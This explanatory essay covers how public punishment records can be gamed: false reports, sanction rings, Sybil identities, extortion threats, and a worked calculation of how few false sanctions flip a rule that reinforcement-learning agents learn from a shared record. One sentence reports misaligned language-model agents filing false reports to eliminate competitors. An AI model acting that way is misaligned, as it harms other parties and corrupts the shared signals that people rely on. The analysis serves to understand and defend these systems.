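# Gaming a punishment signal that everyone can see

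## What a public punishment signal is and where it can be attacked

A public punishment signal is the information that spreads when a group punishes rule-breakers where everyone can see. When a diner leaves a restaurant a one-star review for its dirty kitchen, for example, the restaurant loses some customers, and people who read the review learn that the town's diners disapprove of dirty kitchens. A driver who honks at someone for cutting in likewise hurts the other driver and shows everyone in earshot what counts as bad driving. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) use both examples in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, and they attribute most of a honk's unpleasantness to what drivers understand by it and less to the noise itself. In the experiments in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021)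 similarly found that people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

A *sanction* is any act that punishes someone for what they did, such as a fine, a one-star review, a removal or an exclusion. The *public sanction record* is a record of who punished whom and in what situation, which every participant can read. In Vinitsky and colleagues' version, each entry names an agent that had the chance to punish, the agent it could have punished, the situation as the first agent saw it, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the punishment happened. A 0 counts as approval of what the other agent was doing, as when a driver could have honked at another driver but did not. A honk reaches a few cars, but Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a database that all cars can read and write.

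A *report* is a claim that someone broke a rule, which may or may not lead to a sanction. On a review site, reporting and sanctioning are nearly the same act, since a low rating both alleges a fault and lowers the score. On a content platform they are separate, since a user flags a post and a moderator decides whether to remove it. The *reporter* makes the accusation, the *target* is the person accused, and an *observer* is anyone who reads the record and learns from it. A *false report* is one that the reporter knows is untrue or makes without regard to the truth. A *mistaken report* is an honest error, though it can look identical to a false report on the record.

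### Why groups punish in public

The simplest reason is that one victim often cannot punish hard enough. Hadfield and Weingast (2011) build a theory of law on this in *What is Law?*. In their sense, law can consist of ordinary people, without police, who each decide to stop dealing with a wrongdoer, as long as some institution tells them all what counts as wrong. They cite medieval Iceland, the merchant guilds and Gold Rush California, which apparently kept order without a central enforcer.

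Their model has one seller and two buyers who trade in every period. Each buyer pays a price P in advance, and the seller can save a cost c by delivering something worthless to one of them. Money earned next period is worth a fraction δ of its value today. If only the cheated buyer stays away for a period, the seller gains c now and loses δ(P − c) later, so cheating pays whenever c > δP/(1 + δ). If both buyers stay away, the loss doubles, and cheating pays only when c > 2δP/(1 + 2δ). With a price of 100 and δ at 0.9, the thresholds are about 47 and 64, so a seller who can save 55 will cheat if only the cheated buyer would stay away, but not if both would.

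The second buyer is hard to recruit into a boycott because they lost nothing and would give up a purchase by joining. Hadfield and Weingast think two conditions are needed. First, the buyers must agree that the delivery was wrongful. Neither can see the other's private standards, so a public classification (they call it a "common logic") has to settle the question for both. Second, each buyer must expect that if they don't boycott, the others will conclude that collective punishment is over, which would leave that buyer unprotected next time. Under these conditions, strangers can avoid the same people without having made an agreement.

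Hadfield and Weingast also assume that everyone can observe the seller's deliveries, so no buyer in the model can invent a bad one. That assumption matters here because, when observers have to rely on someone's report, the arrangement doubles the penalty for anyone a liar accuses, just as it does for a cheat.

Publicity also seems to have an effect apart from the size of the penalty. Xiao and Houser (2006), in *Public Implementation Eliminates Detrimental Effects of Punishment on Human Cooperation*, put students in groups of four for 30 rounds. In each round, a player divided 10 experimental dollars between a private account and a group account, where every dollar paid half a dollar to each of the four members. A player earned the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did. In the punishment conditions, each round had a 50% chance of being monitored. The lowest contributor in a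 monitored round lost at most 10% of that round's earnings, too little to make free-riding unprofitable.

When only the punished player learned of the penalty, average contributions were lower in every round than in groups without any punishment, and they ended at about a fifth of the endowment. When the whole group learned that a low contributor had lost money, but not which member it was, contributions exceeded those of the unpunished groups in 26 of the 30 rounds. To test whether publicity merely led players to overestimate their chance of a penalty, Xiao and Houser reran the private version with monitoring in every round, and contributions hardly changed. Each condition had only 24 students, in six groups. The journal version, *Punish in public* (Xiao and Houser, 2011), again attributes the effect of publicity to players being able to see low contributors lose money. The penalty in this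 design always fell on a true lowest contributor, so the results give some idea of the value of an honest signal but don't show how much lying would make it ineffective.

Newcomers gain the most from the record because they do not yet know the rules. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, gave 358 people stories about imaginary societies. In one story, an authority catches somebody "daxing" and takes away all, half or none of the culprit's "jats". Participants judged an act more wrong when the authority punished it than when it went unpunished. The effect was roughly half as large when the story described the authority as not particularly concerned with justice, which suggests that observers judge the punisher and the act together.

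### The chain from act to lesson

A public punishment signal involves five steps: somebody acts, the act is reported, the reports are aggregated, a penalty is imposed, and observers learn from it. An attacker can interfere at any step.

The chain starts with an act, which an attacker can tamper with before anyone makes an accusation. A *provoked sanction* is a penalty that a rival causes by luring the target into a violation or making it look as if the target committed one. The rest of the chain may then work as intended, and may even include an honest bystander who reports the act and a check of the facts that confirms the accusation.

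The obvious way to attack the signal at the reporting stage is to lie. An attacker can also target people who report truthfully, for instance by discrediting them so that their complaints count for less. The natural safeguard is a *verifier*, a person or program that checks whether a report is true before a penalty follows, but many systems have a weak one or none. *AgentValve* (2026) describes registries under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, where agents have been able to post and read feedback about one another since January 2026. According to a measurement study it cites, this feedback rarely comes with declared evidence that the two parties dealt with each other.

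An *aggregation rule*, such as a mean, a median or a threshold, turns many reports into one score or decision. Different rules respond differently to the same attack. Suppose a shop has twenty five-star ratings and a rival adds five one-star ratings. The mean drops from 5 to 4.2, and the median stays at 5. If the platform instead suspends any shop with five one-star ratings, the rival gets the shop suspended. All such rules depend on counting participants, which is why attackers use *Sybil identities*, which one actor runs but the system counts as separate participants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents and warns about any process that treats the number of agents as a signal.

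A guilty party can evade the penalty by *whitewashing*, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. The sanction then applies to a name nobody uses. An innocent target with a real business behind its name can seldom do this. Penalties that observers impose themselves, such as boycotts, are also hard to reverse, because each observer acts alone and may never see a correction.

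The last step is learning, where the attacker cares about what observers conclude from the entry. That depends partly on who appears to have done the punishing. In two experiments, *The source of punishment matters* found that observers formed a stronger impression of a sharing norm, and shared more themselves, when an unfair split was punished by an uninvolved third party rather than by the injured party. The paper deals with honest punishers, but its results imply that a rival who can pass for a bystander will mislead more people than one who complains openly.

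Publicity helps attackers at every step because they can see the signal too. Anyone planning a false report can look up which accusations led to penalties and how many accusations it took. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) therefore assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that the attacker knows the rules of the system.

### The classes of attack

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) provides the most useful classification of attacks. A reputation system collects feedback about participants and turns it into scores that others consult before dealing with them. A public sanction record is such a system, or the negative half of one. The survey assumes that attackers are insiders, meaning members with legitimate access, and distinguishes five classes of attack. The right-hand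 column below applies each class to a public sanction record.

| Class | What the attacker does | Against a public sanction record |
|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion | Falsely raises its own reputation | Drowns real sanctions in invented praise |
| Slander | Supplies false data to lower the reputation of others | Files false reports |
| Whitewashing | Exploits a weakness to repair a reputation it has ruined | Abandons the sanctioned identity |
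| Orchestrated attack | Combines several strategies among colluders with different roles | Forms a sanction ring |
| Denial of service | Prevents the system from calculating or delivering reputations | Swamps the verifier with reports |

How much each class of attack matters depends on what the record contains. Self-promotion requires positive feedback, so a record that contains only punishments is immune to it. Such a record is especially open to whitewashing, because a newcomer's record looks the same as that of someone who has behaved well for ten years. A system that accepts only praise is open to self-promotion but less open to whitewashing. It also prevents slander, but honest members can't use it to warn others about a cheat.

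False reports are a form of slander, and Hoffman and colleagues describe a trade-off in defending against them that no choice of threshold removes. If a marketplace expels sellers after two complaints, it removes cheats quickly but also removes any honest seller whom two people falsely report. Waiting for two hundred complaints defeats small conspiracies but lets cheats operate for longer. Looking at who is complaining doesn't help much, because attackers who behave well except towards one victim are hard to distinguish from honest people complaining about someone who deserved it. Hoffman and colleagues' survey predates language-model agents by more than a decade, but Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, observed the same attack among such agents, with misaligned ones filing false reports to get rid of competitors.

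A *sanction ring* is a group that agrees to punish outsiders and to spare or praise its own members. It is an orchestrated attack because it combines slander with self-promotion. The members need not be visibly connected. Hoffman and colleagues describe two colluders who never interact but both attack the critics of a third. Review bombing, in which many accounts post hostile reviews of one target within a short time, may be orchestrated in this sense or may come from people who are angry independently of one another.

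A 2007 technical report by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru also counted slander as denial of service when it lowered a victim's reputation until the victim could no longer use the system. The 2009 version, which has the same title, drops this. The older definition fits systems where enough false reports get a participant removed.

Provoked sanctions fit the scheme badly. Slander involves false data, but when a rival has lured the target into a real violation, the data are true. Only the variant with manufactured evidence comes close to slander, and even then the person who files the report may believe it. The fit is probably poor because the taxonomy begins with feedback, one step after the act.

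Hoffman and colleagues treat Sybil identities as a means of carrying out several classes of attack, not as a separate class. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011), in an overview of reputation systems with strategic users, list them as one of three threats, alongside whitewashing and a lack of effort or honesty in feedback. The difference matters little, but the mention of effort is useful because it covers reporters who never checked whether the accusation was true.

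### Two separate harms

Public punishment can go wrong by hurting an innocent target, by teaching observers a rule that the group does not hold, or by doing both.

Innocent people are punished even when nobody lies. *Self governance in noisy social dilemmas* reports that when players in a cooperation game could see one another's behaviour only imperfectly, misdirected punishment increased greatly and cooperation fell. Most participants were willing to pay a modest price for better information. Because honest mistakes happen, a liar whose accusation turns out to be false can usually claim to have made one.

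Suppose a competitor posts a fake review claiming there are rats in a spotless kitchen. Readers avoid a restaurant that did nothing wrong, but the rule they learn, that kitchens should be clean, is one diners actually hold. Now suppose a small group gives one star to every restaurant that closes on Sundays, and gives that as the reason. The reviews are accurate, but readers may conclude that diners in general object to Sunday closing, when nearly all of them don't care.

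The two harms occur together when observers can see what the target was doing but not what it was accused of. A newcomer who hears drivers honk at a car keeping to the speed limit may decide that the limit need not be taken seriously. Entries in the format of Vinitsky and colleagues give a situation and a verdict but no accusation, and their learning agent infers the rules from these entries. Omissions can mislead in the same way. If a sanction ring never punishes its own members, their conduct goes into the record as approved.

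A wrong rule in this sense is a false belief about what the group disapproves of. A rule can be accurate and still be bad. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that real norms may be pointless or may discriminate against a class of people. An accurate record of a discriminatory norm spreads that norm, and protection against false reports doesn't prevent this.

How much a false sanction misleads people depends on their prior beliefs. In experiments by Radkani and colleagues, punishment changed people's opinions of an act most when they were unsure about the act and trusted the authority. When they already believed the act was harmless, their opinions changed much less, and they concluded that the authority was biased against the target. A false sanction for something familiar may therefore destroy some of the punisher's credibility and leave the rule intact, while one for something new is more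 likely to be believed. However, the experiments used stories about a single named authority, and people may be slower to suspect bias in a score that appears to come from hundreds of strangers.

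## How learning agents infer rules from public sanctions, and what false sanctions teach them

Vinitsky and colleagues built software agents that start with no knowledge of their world and learn by trial and error to collect rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. The agents have no opinions about what is wrong, so they have to take their rules from a public sanction record that all of them can read. An act counts as a transgression only if the group has punished similar acts before, so a dishonest punishment can in principle change the rule.

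### The Classifier Norm Model

The agents move around a small grid and can punish one another with a short-range "zapping" beam. Whenever agent i has agent j in range, the game broadcasts a record entry (i, j, c, z), where c is the context as i saw it and z is 1 for a zap and 0 for none. In the experiments, c is a single image, which is enough because the game colours agents by their recent behaviour. An agent that has just planted a red berry turns red, and one that has been eating turns grey.

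Each agent trains its own *classifier*, a neural network that takes a context c and outputs Ψ(c), an estimate of the probability that the group would punish what the image shows. Training adjusts the network to reduce a cross-entropy loss over M entries:

L = (1/M) Σ [ −z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

Confident errors add the most to the sum. If the classifier puts the probability of a sanction at 0.9, the entry adds about 0.1 when a sanction follows and about 2.3 when none does. The broadcast includes the identities i and j, but the loss does not use them. Unlike people, these agents therefore learn exactly as much from a jealous rival's sanction as from an uninvolved bystander's.

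The predictions affect behaviour through a *pseudoreward*, which the model adds to the agent's reward from the game. An agent that punishes gets +α if its classifier puts the probability of group disapproval at 0.5 or more, and −β if the probability is lower. An agent that doesn't punish gets no pseudoreward. In the main experiments, the penalty β is twice the reward α. Agents also learn to avoid behaviour that gets them zapped, because a zap lowers their rewards.

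The classifier stops learning after a fixed number of steps to prevent forgetting. The main text of the paper gives this number as 5×10⁷, while the appendix gives 10⁸ for one of the two games and 5×10⁷ for the other. Once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the record contains no new examples of it, and a network that keeps training may forget what it learned about that behaviour.

### What the groups learned

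Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games where agents do well only if they share tedious work and agree on which work to do.

In *Allelopathic Harvest*, sixteen agents eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so the group eats best if everyone plants the same colour. Half the agents get twice as much from red berries as from the others, half favour green in the same way, and none favour blue. Planting also takes time away from eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to the others.

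In *Clean Up with Startup Problem*, agents eat apples, which grow faster when the group cleans up mainly one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, a first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

The baseline was the same learning algorithm without the norm model, compared over 20 independent training runs of the berry game and 10 of the clean-up game. With the norm model, the leading berry colour came to occupy more than half of the field on average, and groups in the clean-up game settled on one kind of pollution. Total rewards rose in both games, even after subtracting the rewards lost through punishment. Agents with the norm model zapped about as often as the baseline agents in the berry game and more often in the clean-up game, so the improvement must have come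 from how they used the beam.

However, nothing steers a group towards the best available rule. The agents amplify weak patterns in zapping that is random at first, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. If a group happens to plant a lot of blue berries early on and to punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to label blue planting as approved, and the group keeps planting blue. Several runs ended with mostly blue fields, although no agent prefers that outcome to red or green, and this did not require any false sanctions.

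Vinitsky and colleagues then altered the design in the clean-up game, with ten runs for each change. When the classifier was never frozen, total reward rose quickly and then decayed. They could not establish why. One possible explanation they offer is forgetting. Another is that free-riding disappears faster than random zapping, so stray zaps hit cooperative agents and the classifier learns to recommend punishing them. When each agent learned only from sanctions it had observed directly, groups still beat the baseline but did worse than with the public record, probably because each classifier had far fewer examples. Setting both α and β to 0.9 lowered rewards slightly. An apple is worth 1, so an agent could then break the group's norm to get an apple and still gain overall.

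Agents sometimes zap each other to compete for food, and the public record logs these zaps in the same way as any others. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first "norm" the classifiers learn may be as crude as zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry. The training data therefore includes self-interested punishment from the start, even when no agent is trying to corrupt it.

### How many false sanctions change a rule

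Vinitsky and colleagues did not test an adversary, so what follows is an inference from how the classifier learns. In these games, accusing and punishing are the same act. An agent issues a false sanction when it zaps another for behaviour the group does not disapprove of, wanting the others to believe that the group does.

The loss given above weights all entries equally, but the version used in training, described in the paper's appendix, does not. From each batch of data, the program draws 32 events with a punishment and 1,024 without, and averages the loss over each group separately. The two groups therefore carry equal total weight, however rare punishment is. The likely reason for this balancing is that a classifier trained on the raw record could do quite well by predicting that nobody ever punishes anything.

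Suppose there are N opportunities to punish and S sanctions in all. A behaviour c appears in n of the opportunities and draws s of the sanctions. A classifier that minimises the balanced loss perfectly will output

Ψ(c) = (s/S) / [ s/S + (n − s)/(N − S) ]

This reaches 0.5 when s/n ≥ S/N, so the classifier predicts disapproval of a behaviour once the group punishes it at least as often as it punishes the average behaviour. When sanctions are rare, a very low rate of punishment is enough.

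Suppose a harmless behaviour c appears in 100 of 1,000 opportunities, and all 50 honest sanctions are for other things. If an attacker adds five false sanctions of c, its punishment rate rises to 5%, just under the new average of 5.5%. A sixth raises c's rate to 6%, above the new average of 5.6%, and the classifier starts to treat c as forbidden. Under the unbalanced loss, the classifier would output the share of cases in which c was punished, so the attacker would need 50 false sanctions to bring that share to one half.

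| Honest sanctions of other behaviour | Opportunities showing c | False sanctions needed, balanced loss | False sanctions needed, unbalanced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 6 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 500 | 50 | 250 |

With only 10 honest sanctions, two false ones are enough to corrupt the signal. It is therefore easiest to corrupt when compliance is good, because there is little to punish and the average falls. If there are no honest sanctions at all, a single false one makes c the most punished behaviour on record. It has been suggested that stray zaps eventually taught classifiers to punish cooperative agents, which would be much the same effect produced by accident.

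Rare behaviour is also easy to condemn, as the third row shows. This is a problem because most new behaviour is rare, and observers have the least other evidence about new behaviour.

Once the classifier's output for c passes 0.5, the pseudoreward for punishing c changes sign. In the berry game it goes from −0.4 to +0.2, whether the output is 0.51 or 0.99. Honest agents then earn a bonus for zapping anyone who does c. Their zaps are recorded as further sanctions, which raise the punishment rate of c and might let the attacker stop. Until then the attacker has to keep going, because the classifier receives a long stream of opportunities and six in every thousand must be false sanctions. The attacker does not need accomplices or Sybil identities, because the loss does not depend on who did the punishing.

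Making a forbidden behaviour look permitted is much harder than making a harmless one look forbidden. Suppose the group punishes some behaviour d in 30 of the 100 cases where it appears, and punishes nothing else. The balanced classifier learns the rule because 30% is far above the average of 3%. An unbalanced one would output 0.3 and miss it. Friends of the offenders could add approvals to the record by standing near them without zapping, but d would still be the only punished behaviour, so its rate would stay above average. They could instead raise the average above 30% by punishing other things, but that would take 271 false sanctions.

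These figures assume a classifier that fits the record perfectly and has ample data for every behaviour. A real network generalises between similar images, so honest approval of lookalike behaviour might dilute the false sanctions, or the false rule might spread to the lookalikes. The network also learns from random samples, and sampling noise would often hide a margin as thin as 6% against 5.6%. The beam's short range and cooldown also limit an attacker, and zapping takes time away from eating. The figures are most useful as a guide to which conditions make corruption easy.

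### Freezing an early mistake

The freeze makes the timing of an attack very important. Training in the berry game ran for about 5×10⁸ steps, and for at least four-fifths of that time each classifier applied rules it had learned in the first fifth. If false sanctions had flipped a rule before the freeze, later honest approvals could not correct it, because the classifier would no longer learn from them. Agents might drift away from enforcing the flipped rule, but they would still receive pseudoreward for enforcing it.

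The rules are also easiest to influence in the early period. While agents zap at random, they punish every behaviour at roughly the average rate, so every behaviour is close to the threshold. A small but consistent bias can then decide which side a behaviour ends up on. This probably partly explains the blue fields.

After the freeze, false sanctions still hurt their targets but can't change what the classifiers predict. Leaving the classifiers unfrozen lets them correct mistakes, but it also lets false sanctions keep changing their predictions. In the clean-up game, groups without a freeze did worse even though nobody was attacking them. Vinitsky and colleagues tested only two freezing points and no freeze, so it is unclear whether a compromise, such as periodically unfreezing the classifiers, would work better.

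### When a wrong rule does some good

Punishing something harmless does not necessarily leave a group worse off. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, put eight learning agents in a world with plenty of berries, one type of which is poisonous. The poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it cuts the value of each later berry from 4 points to 1. This delay makes it hard for agents to learn which berry poisoned them.

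The experiment had three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. When an agent ate one, the other agents saw it change colour, and any agent that zapped it gained 15 points while the zapped agent lost 35. The third condition added a "silly rule", an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and they spent even less time poisoned when the silly rule was added. Köster and colleagues attribute this further improvement to extra practice at punishing. Early in training, two taboos produce more violations than one, so agents get better at punishing sooner. Reliable punishment then makes it easier to learn which berries to avoid. Across the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79).

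The benefit to total reward was temporary, though. Only the third and fourth of ten successive training periods showed a significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons. Each punishment also lost the group a net 20 points, so the group kept losing points for as long as it enforced a pointless rule.

*Legible Normativity*, by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, describes another advantage of silly rules. In the model, a dense set of them lets agents find out faster and more accurately whether the group effectively enforces the rules that matter. A newcomer who sees people told off for wearing the wrong hat learns that the group enforces its rules.

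Köster and colleagues fixed the rules in advance, and the game marked violators without error. An agent that zapped an unmarked target lost 20 points, and avoiding this was the first thing the populations learned. The silly rule was arbitrary, but the agents punished for breaking it had in fact broken it, so the results do not show that false sanctions are harmless or useful. In the Classifier Norm Model, nothing checks a zap against a rule, because the zaps determine the rule.

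The pseudoreward discourages unpopular punishment only weakly. In the berry game the penalty is 0.4, while a berry is worth 1 or 2, so an agent that gets even one extra berry by zapping a rival still gains more than it loses. An attacker can also build an agent without the pseudoreward.

### Observers who are harder to teach

The calculation above assumes that observers treat the record as their only evidence and act on whatever it implies. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) instead describes a learner that considers several possible rules and updates their probabilities as it watches others behave. Sanctions are not central to the paper, but it notes that they are both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it. It also notes that an agent might punish strategically to change what others believe about the norms. A false sanction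 can change beliefs in the same way.

Language models seem to learn little from seeing others punished. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place with one of 50 hidden and deliberately arbitrary rules, such as a particular shape for the queue. For 200 steps, the newcomer runs errands in a group of six to ten agents, and a red X appears on anyone who breaks the rule. The newcomer must then complete new errands without breaking it.

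Claude Opus 5 did best of the models tested, succeeding in 55.3% of episodes, compared with 44.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the difficulty was in working out the rule. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%.

The models' stated beliefs about the rule improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that it had to keep its distance from members of another group. It saw other agents make 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this belief, but revised it only after receiving a penalty itself. Human participants mostly said that they relied on watching others or on both sources equally.

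The sanctions in NormGym are always accurate, unlike the reports in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments with language-model agents. Li and colleagues leave noisy feedback to future work. If the pattern holds for false sanctions, an attacker would teach such a model little by punishing a third party and more by punishing the model directly. The model would also be slow to correct its mistakes. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps, then levelled off short of the correct rule even though sanctions kept arriving.

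People who watch others punish may copy the punishing without adopting the judgement behind it. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, 2026) asked 314 people in Quebec how inappropriate they found 17 everyday violations, such as swearing at a daycare, and what they would do about each. The options were to do nothing, gossip, avoid the person or make a derogatory remark. Participants then saw how 22 strangers had supposedly reacted to 22 other violations. About two-thirds of the reactions were of one type, which varied by condition, and only three were to do nothing. Participants then answered the original questions again.

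Participants had become more willing to punish, usually in the way they had just seen. Among those who had watched others gossip, the estimated probability of choosing gossip rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. Participants' ratings of the acts hardly changed, except that they rated acts they had first left unpunished and later chose to punish 0.23 points worse on a seven-point scale.

Désilets and colleagues had no group that watched a tolerant crowd, so some of the general increase might have come from answering the questions twice. Participants also rated different acts from the ones they saw others react to, and most people already have a view on swearing at a daycare. Even so, the result suggests that false sanctions could make a group more punitive without convincing anyone that the target's behaviour was wrong. The Classifier Norm Model cannot represent this, because its agents' only opinion of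 an act is whether the group would punish it.

### Do false sanctions snowball?

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* sets out the familiar argument that early errors in public ratings reinforce themselves: a few people choose the worse option, their choice makes it look popular, and others follow. The Classifier Norm Model behaves this way once a rule has flipped. A large experiment with real voters found this effect with false praise but much less with false criticism.

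In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor report a five-month experiment on a news site where users rate one another's comments. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive a false upvote, a false downvote or no false vote as soon as they appeared. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups had to come from the false votes, not the quality of the comments.

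According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than an untreated one. Comments with a false upvote also had a 25% higher average final rating and were 30% more likely to end up with a very high score.

The false downvotes made later users more likely to downvote these comments, as the cascade story predicts, but also more likely to upvote them, by a larger margin. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that the net effect was slightly positive and not significantly different from zero. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary for general readers, Taylor (2013) describes some people as following the negative rating and others as correcting it.

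The correction probably depended on conditions that an attacker's target cannot count on. Users could read the comment and judge it, whereas someone looking up a restaurant has usually not seen its kitchen. Disagreeing also took only one click, and on such a site one upvote cancels one downvote. Under the balanced loss, one approval would not cancel one sanction. In the example with six false sanctions, the record holds 56 sanctions and 944 approvals, so each sanction weighs about as much as 17 approvals.

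The experiment also tested only one false vote per comment, so it provides little evidence about what happens when fifty arrive at once and users have to decide whether all fifty voters are wrong. False upvotes produced herding on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, general news or "fun".

Duncan Watts, a social influence researcher not involved in the study, told MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally inclined to be positive. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the herding partly to users' tendency to upvote. On a site where people mostly come to complain, users might do less to counter the same false downvote.

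## False accusations and the threat of making them

A false report pays when

πG > (1 − π)L + c

where π is the chance that whoever decides the case believes it, G is the reporter's gain from the target's punishment, L is the penalty for a rejected report and c is the cost of filing one. Put differently, π has to exceed (L + c)/(G + L). Suppose that G is 10 and c is 0.1. If rejected reports carry no penalty, a liar needs only a 1% chance of success. With a penalty of 10, the liar needs slightly more than 50%.

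The gain also depends on how many others share it. When a marketplace expels a seller, the remaining sellers divide up its customers, no matter who filed the report. If those customers are worth 10 in total, the remaining seller in a market of two gets all 10, while each of the ten remaining sellers in a market of eleven gets 1.

| Penalty for a rejected report | Chance of success needed, two sellers | Chance of success needed, eleven sellers |
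|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 55% |
| 10 | 51% | 92% |

With 101 sellers, each survivor gains 0.1, which barely covers the filing cost even if the report is certain to succeed. Sellers in large markets should therefore file fewer false reports. This assumes that the survivors split the expelled seller's trade equally. But a runner-up who gets the market leader expelled may pick up most of the leader's trade, however many small sellers there are.

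### Dishonest ratings in a contest for a bonus

*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) describes a contest in which lying carried no penalty. In each of 20 sessions, eight students spent 30 minutes printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Each student then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated the quality of one envelope from each pile between 0 and 1. An experimenter did the same. Later, a US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the result counted and rated all the envelopes, which gave Carpenter and colleagues counts and ratings close to the truth.

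Students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some sessions the top producer also won $25. The experimenter alone decided the winner in half of these sessions. In the other half, the winner depended on the average of all eight assessments, seven of them by rivals, so a student had the best chance of winning by reporting zero for everyone else.

| Condition | Envelopes finished | Quality-adjusted output, letter carrier | Quality-adjusted output, rivals |
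|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, rivals' ratings ignored | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, rivals' ratings count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

Without a bonus, students rated one another slightly generously. When their ratings could help them win a bonus, they marked rivals down by two envelopes on average. They also marked rivals down by about one envelope when there was a bonus but their ratings had no effect on it, although the evidence is weaker (p = 0.09). Carpenter and colleagues see this marking down without any gain as an emotional reaction to competing.

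Few students lied as much as the payoff condition implies they should. In the sessions where ratings mattered, students counted a rival's envelopes 280 times and reported zero only nine times. Most people apparently find lying unpleasant, which adds to c. Underrating the quality of a rival's work was more common, perhaps because nobody can prove that a low opinion is insincere.

Students systematically undercounted a rival's output only when the rival had produced more than they had. They counted a lead of four envelopes as about three. This fits the idea that people attack whoever is ahead of them, but every session had eight students, so the experiment can't show whether people lie less when they have more competitors.

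Students also finished fewer envelopes when rivals' ratings counted than when there was no bonus. Only 60% of the students in that contest said they had expected an accurate count, compared with 89% across the whole experiment. Once Carpenter and colleagues controlled for this expectation, the drop in quality-adjusted output disappeared, so they conclude that students held back because they expected others to cheat them. However, the question came at the end of the session, so some answers may reflect hindsight. The journal version, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), keeps the main conclusion that tournaments increase effort only when there is no office politics.

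### Demanding payment for silence

Threatening to report someone can be profitable even when filing the report would not be. If the target gives in, the person making the threat never files the report and so avoids both the filing cost and the risk of a penalty. Customers and strangers can demand money this way, as well as rivals.

Barron and Guo (2020), in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, show that such threats can destroy the cooperation that public punishment is supposed to support. In their model, a long-lived principal deals with a new agent in every period. On Airbnb, for example, the guest is the principal and the hosts are the agents. Each period has three steps:

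1. The agent chooses how much effort to make and gives the principal a threat, which specifies the public message that the agent will send after each possible payment.
2. The principal, who has seen the effort and the threat, decides how much to pay.
3. The agent sends the message that the threat specified, and everyone sees it.

Later agents see the message but not the effort or the payment behind it. The principal's profit is the value of the effort minus the payment, and the agent's is the payment minus the cost of the effort.

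Suppose effort e costs the agent e²/2, and money earned next period is worth 0.9 of its value today. If agents could not make threats, the best arrangement would be an effort of 1, which costs the agent 0.5. The principal pays 0.5 and keeps 0.5. If she refuses to pay, the agent reports her and no later agent works for her. She would lose future profits worth 4.5 today, so she pays.

Now suppose an agent makes no effort and threatens to send the same bad report unless the principal pays 0.49. She pays, because the report would cost her far more. The agent keeps the full 0.49, while an agent who works hard is paid 0.5, which only covers the cost of the effort. (An idle agent could demand almost 4.5.) Since every agent has this option, none works. The principal then has no future profits to lose, so the threats stop working and payments also fall to zero. Barron and Guo prove that this is the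 only equilibrium.

Making the punishment milder does not solve the problem, because any report damaging enough to make the principal pay a hard-working agent would also make her pay an idle one. Barron and Guo define an agent's *leverage* as the largest loss the agent can inflict with a report, and their solution is to give agents more leverage when they work harder.

Investigating the agents' effort weakens an idle agent's threat to make a false complaint. Suppose an investigator publishes a finding after each payment, and harder work makes a favourable finding more likely. Later agents can then ignore any complaint from an agent who received an unfavourable finding. An idle agent will probably receive one, so its threat gives it little leverage. Because the investigation is imperfect, it still has some, and the principal has to leave agents a profit to make working worthwhile.

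Investigating the principal's payment usually does not help. An investigation can show that she paid too little, but not whether the agent deserved anything. For a given threat, her best payment is the same whether or not the agent worked, so an idle agent can still collect it. The exception is an investigation whose accuracy varies with the payment in exactly the way that makes her indifferent between two amounts. Even then, she must occasionally suffer a punishment she did nothing to deserve.

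The table continues the numerical example. In its third row, the chance of a favourable finding equals the agent's effort.

| Situation | Agent's effort | Payment | Principal's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent can make threats | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every agent can make threats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every agent can, but someone investigates effort | 0.5 | 0.25 on average | 0.25 |
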